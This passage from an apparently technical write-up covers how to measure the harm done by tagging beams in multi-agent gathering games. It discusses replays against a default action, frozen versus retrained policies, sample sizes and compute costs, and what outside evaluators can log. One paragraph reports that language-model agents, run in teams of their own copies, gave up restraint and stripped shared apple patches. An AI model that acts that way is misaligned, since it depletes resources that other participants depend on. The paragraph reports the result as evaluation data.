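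Adding up the losses from single hits doesn't give the total effect of zapping. Five hits at four apples each add up to a loss of 20, even though the hits together produce a gain. The sum is wrong because each replay removes only one hit and leaves the others in place, along with whatever they do to keep the apples growing back.

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the harm from the single hit also depends on the default $d$. Measured against standing still, the harm is four apples if $d$ is 40, two if $d$ is 32 and zero if $d$ is 25.

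### Frozen and retrained agents

A researcher who disables the beams also has to decide whether to freeze the agents' policies or retrain the agents from scratch without beams. Agents with frozen policies keep doing what they learned when the beams worked. They may still fire, which now wastes a step, and they may still avoid a patch whose owner can no longer zap them.

In the invented case, frozen agents might keep picking with restraint for the rest of the episode, and the victim might finish with 45 apples because nobody removes it. Tagging would then seem to have reduced its total by 15. Only retraining would produce the collapse and the figure of 22. Both results are valid, since the frozen replay measures what the hits did in that episode, while retraining measures how the availability of beams changed everyone's habits. A frozen replay would miss the deterrent effect of a beam that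 nobody fires, because the rivals would keep away anyway.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and because its results vary from run to run, one retrained group isn't enough. *D'BEAST* (2026), which studies driving agents, offers an intermediate step that takes less computation, for agents that store what they have learned in a table. It repeats the original training updates in order but leaves out the bad experiences, or keeps them and removes only their penalties. For a beam that both fines and removes its victim, the second option could show how much the victim had learned from the fine alone. But the method reuses the agent's original experiences, so it doesn't model how an agent that had learned differently would have explored. For example, a group that had never met a beam would have gone to different places and picked different apples.

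Language-model agents complicate the distinction. The agents in *OpenSocialJax* had fixed networks but kept notes from one trial to the next. From the third trial on, almost all Claude agents in teams of their own copies concluded that restraint was not worthwhile, because others stripped the patches anyway. Stripping a patch in the first trial could therefore leave the others with fewer apples in the fifth. To include that loss, a replay would have to restore every agent's notes and continue to the end of the last trial.

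### How many replays it takes

The number of pairs depends on how much the difference between the branches varies. If $G_1$ and $G_0$ are the victim's rewards in the two branches, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_1 - G_0) = \mathrm{Var}(G_1) + \mathrm{Var}(G_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_1, G_0).$$

Branches that share the same random draws have outcomes that rise and fall together, so their covariance is positive and the difference between them varies less. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays language agents' decisions in pairs, warns that the covariance can also be negative, which makes the difference vary more. It recommends measuring the covariance before choosing how to link the branches.

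Suppose the victim's reward has a standard deviation of six apples in each branch, and the researcher wants to know the loss to within one apple with 95% confidence. This takes about 277 pairs if rewards in the two branches are uncorrelated, and about 28 if their correlation is 0.9.

Measuring the loss this way takes little compute for small trained networks. Running 28 pairs of simulations for each of 40 hits, with an average of 500 steps left in the episode, requires about 1.1 million steps. Leibo and colleagues trained each pair of agents in Gathering for 40 million steps.

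Replaying hits takes much more computation when the agents are language models. From the middle of a 400-step trial, five agents need 1,000 model calls to finish one branch, so measuring a single hit with 28 pairs of branches takes 56,000 calls. Someone using a model through a company's interface often can't fix its random choices, so the two branches in a pair no longer share the same randomness after the restart. Measuring the hit then takes 277 pairs, or 554,000 calls. It would be more practical to replay a random sample of hits and accept a wider margin of error.

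Running more replays won't correct an error in how the saved state is restored. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) tested the effect of noisy replays with programming agents. Averaging two samples instead of one recovered a little of the lost performance, but the paper cautions that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift. In a grid world, a saved state might omit the timers of players who are out, so that they all return at once. Every replay would then begin with too many pickers, and the estimated loss could converge on the wrong value.

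### What an outside evaluator can log

Someone with only the logs of finished episodes can count firings and hits, add up the time each player spent out of play, and make the rough estimate from removal time and picking rate. The logs must record each player's reward separately at every step. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) prints such a log for a grid world with two actors. At one step the total reward is −35.4, and only the separate rewards show that one actor received −25.2 and the other −10.2.

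An evaluator who can run the agents but not save the game partway through can compare whole episodes, for instance by blocking one agent's fire action from the first step and seeing how the others do. To replay a single hit, the evaluator also needs the full state of the game, the random number sequences, and each agent's memory or notes. The agents' weights aren't needed if the developer lets the evaluator query the agents from a restored state. Retraining the agents requires the developer's training code and a lot of computing power, so an outsider will usually have to ask the developer to do it.

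Developers who don't want to share the simulator could still save a snapshot before every firing and before a random sample of other steps. Without the other steps, an evaluator could find only the harm caused by firing.

### Figures to report together

Four figures would give a reader most of what a beam count leaves out.

| Figure | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Firings, with the steps they are divided by | How often an agent uses the beam, including misses | Whether anyone was in the way |
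| Hits, by shooter and target | Who hit whom, and whether one player took most of the hits | What each hit cost |
| Time out, for each player | How much playing time the hits took away | Fines, and what the lost steps were worth |
| Each player's loss, with the baseline named and the policies frozen or retrained | The apples or points that an act or a practice cost | What the act was for |

The entry for the invented player might list 12 firings by rivals in 1,000 steps, five hits, 125 steps out of the game, a loss of four apples per hit compared with the shooter standing still (frozen policies), and a gain of eight apples compared with a game without beams (retrained policies). The entry for an agent that never fires but takes one apple too many from the patch described at the start of this section would list no firings, hits or time out, and a loss of 3.0 apples spread over eleven other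 players.
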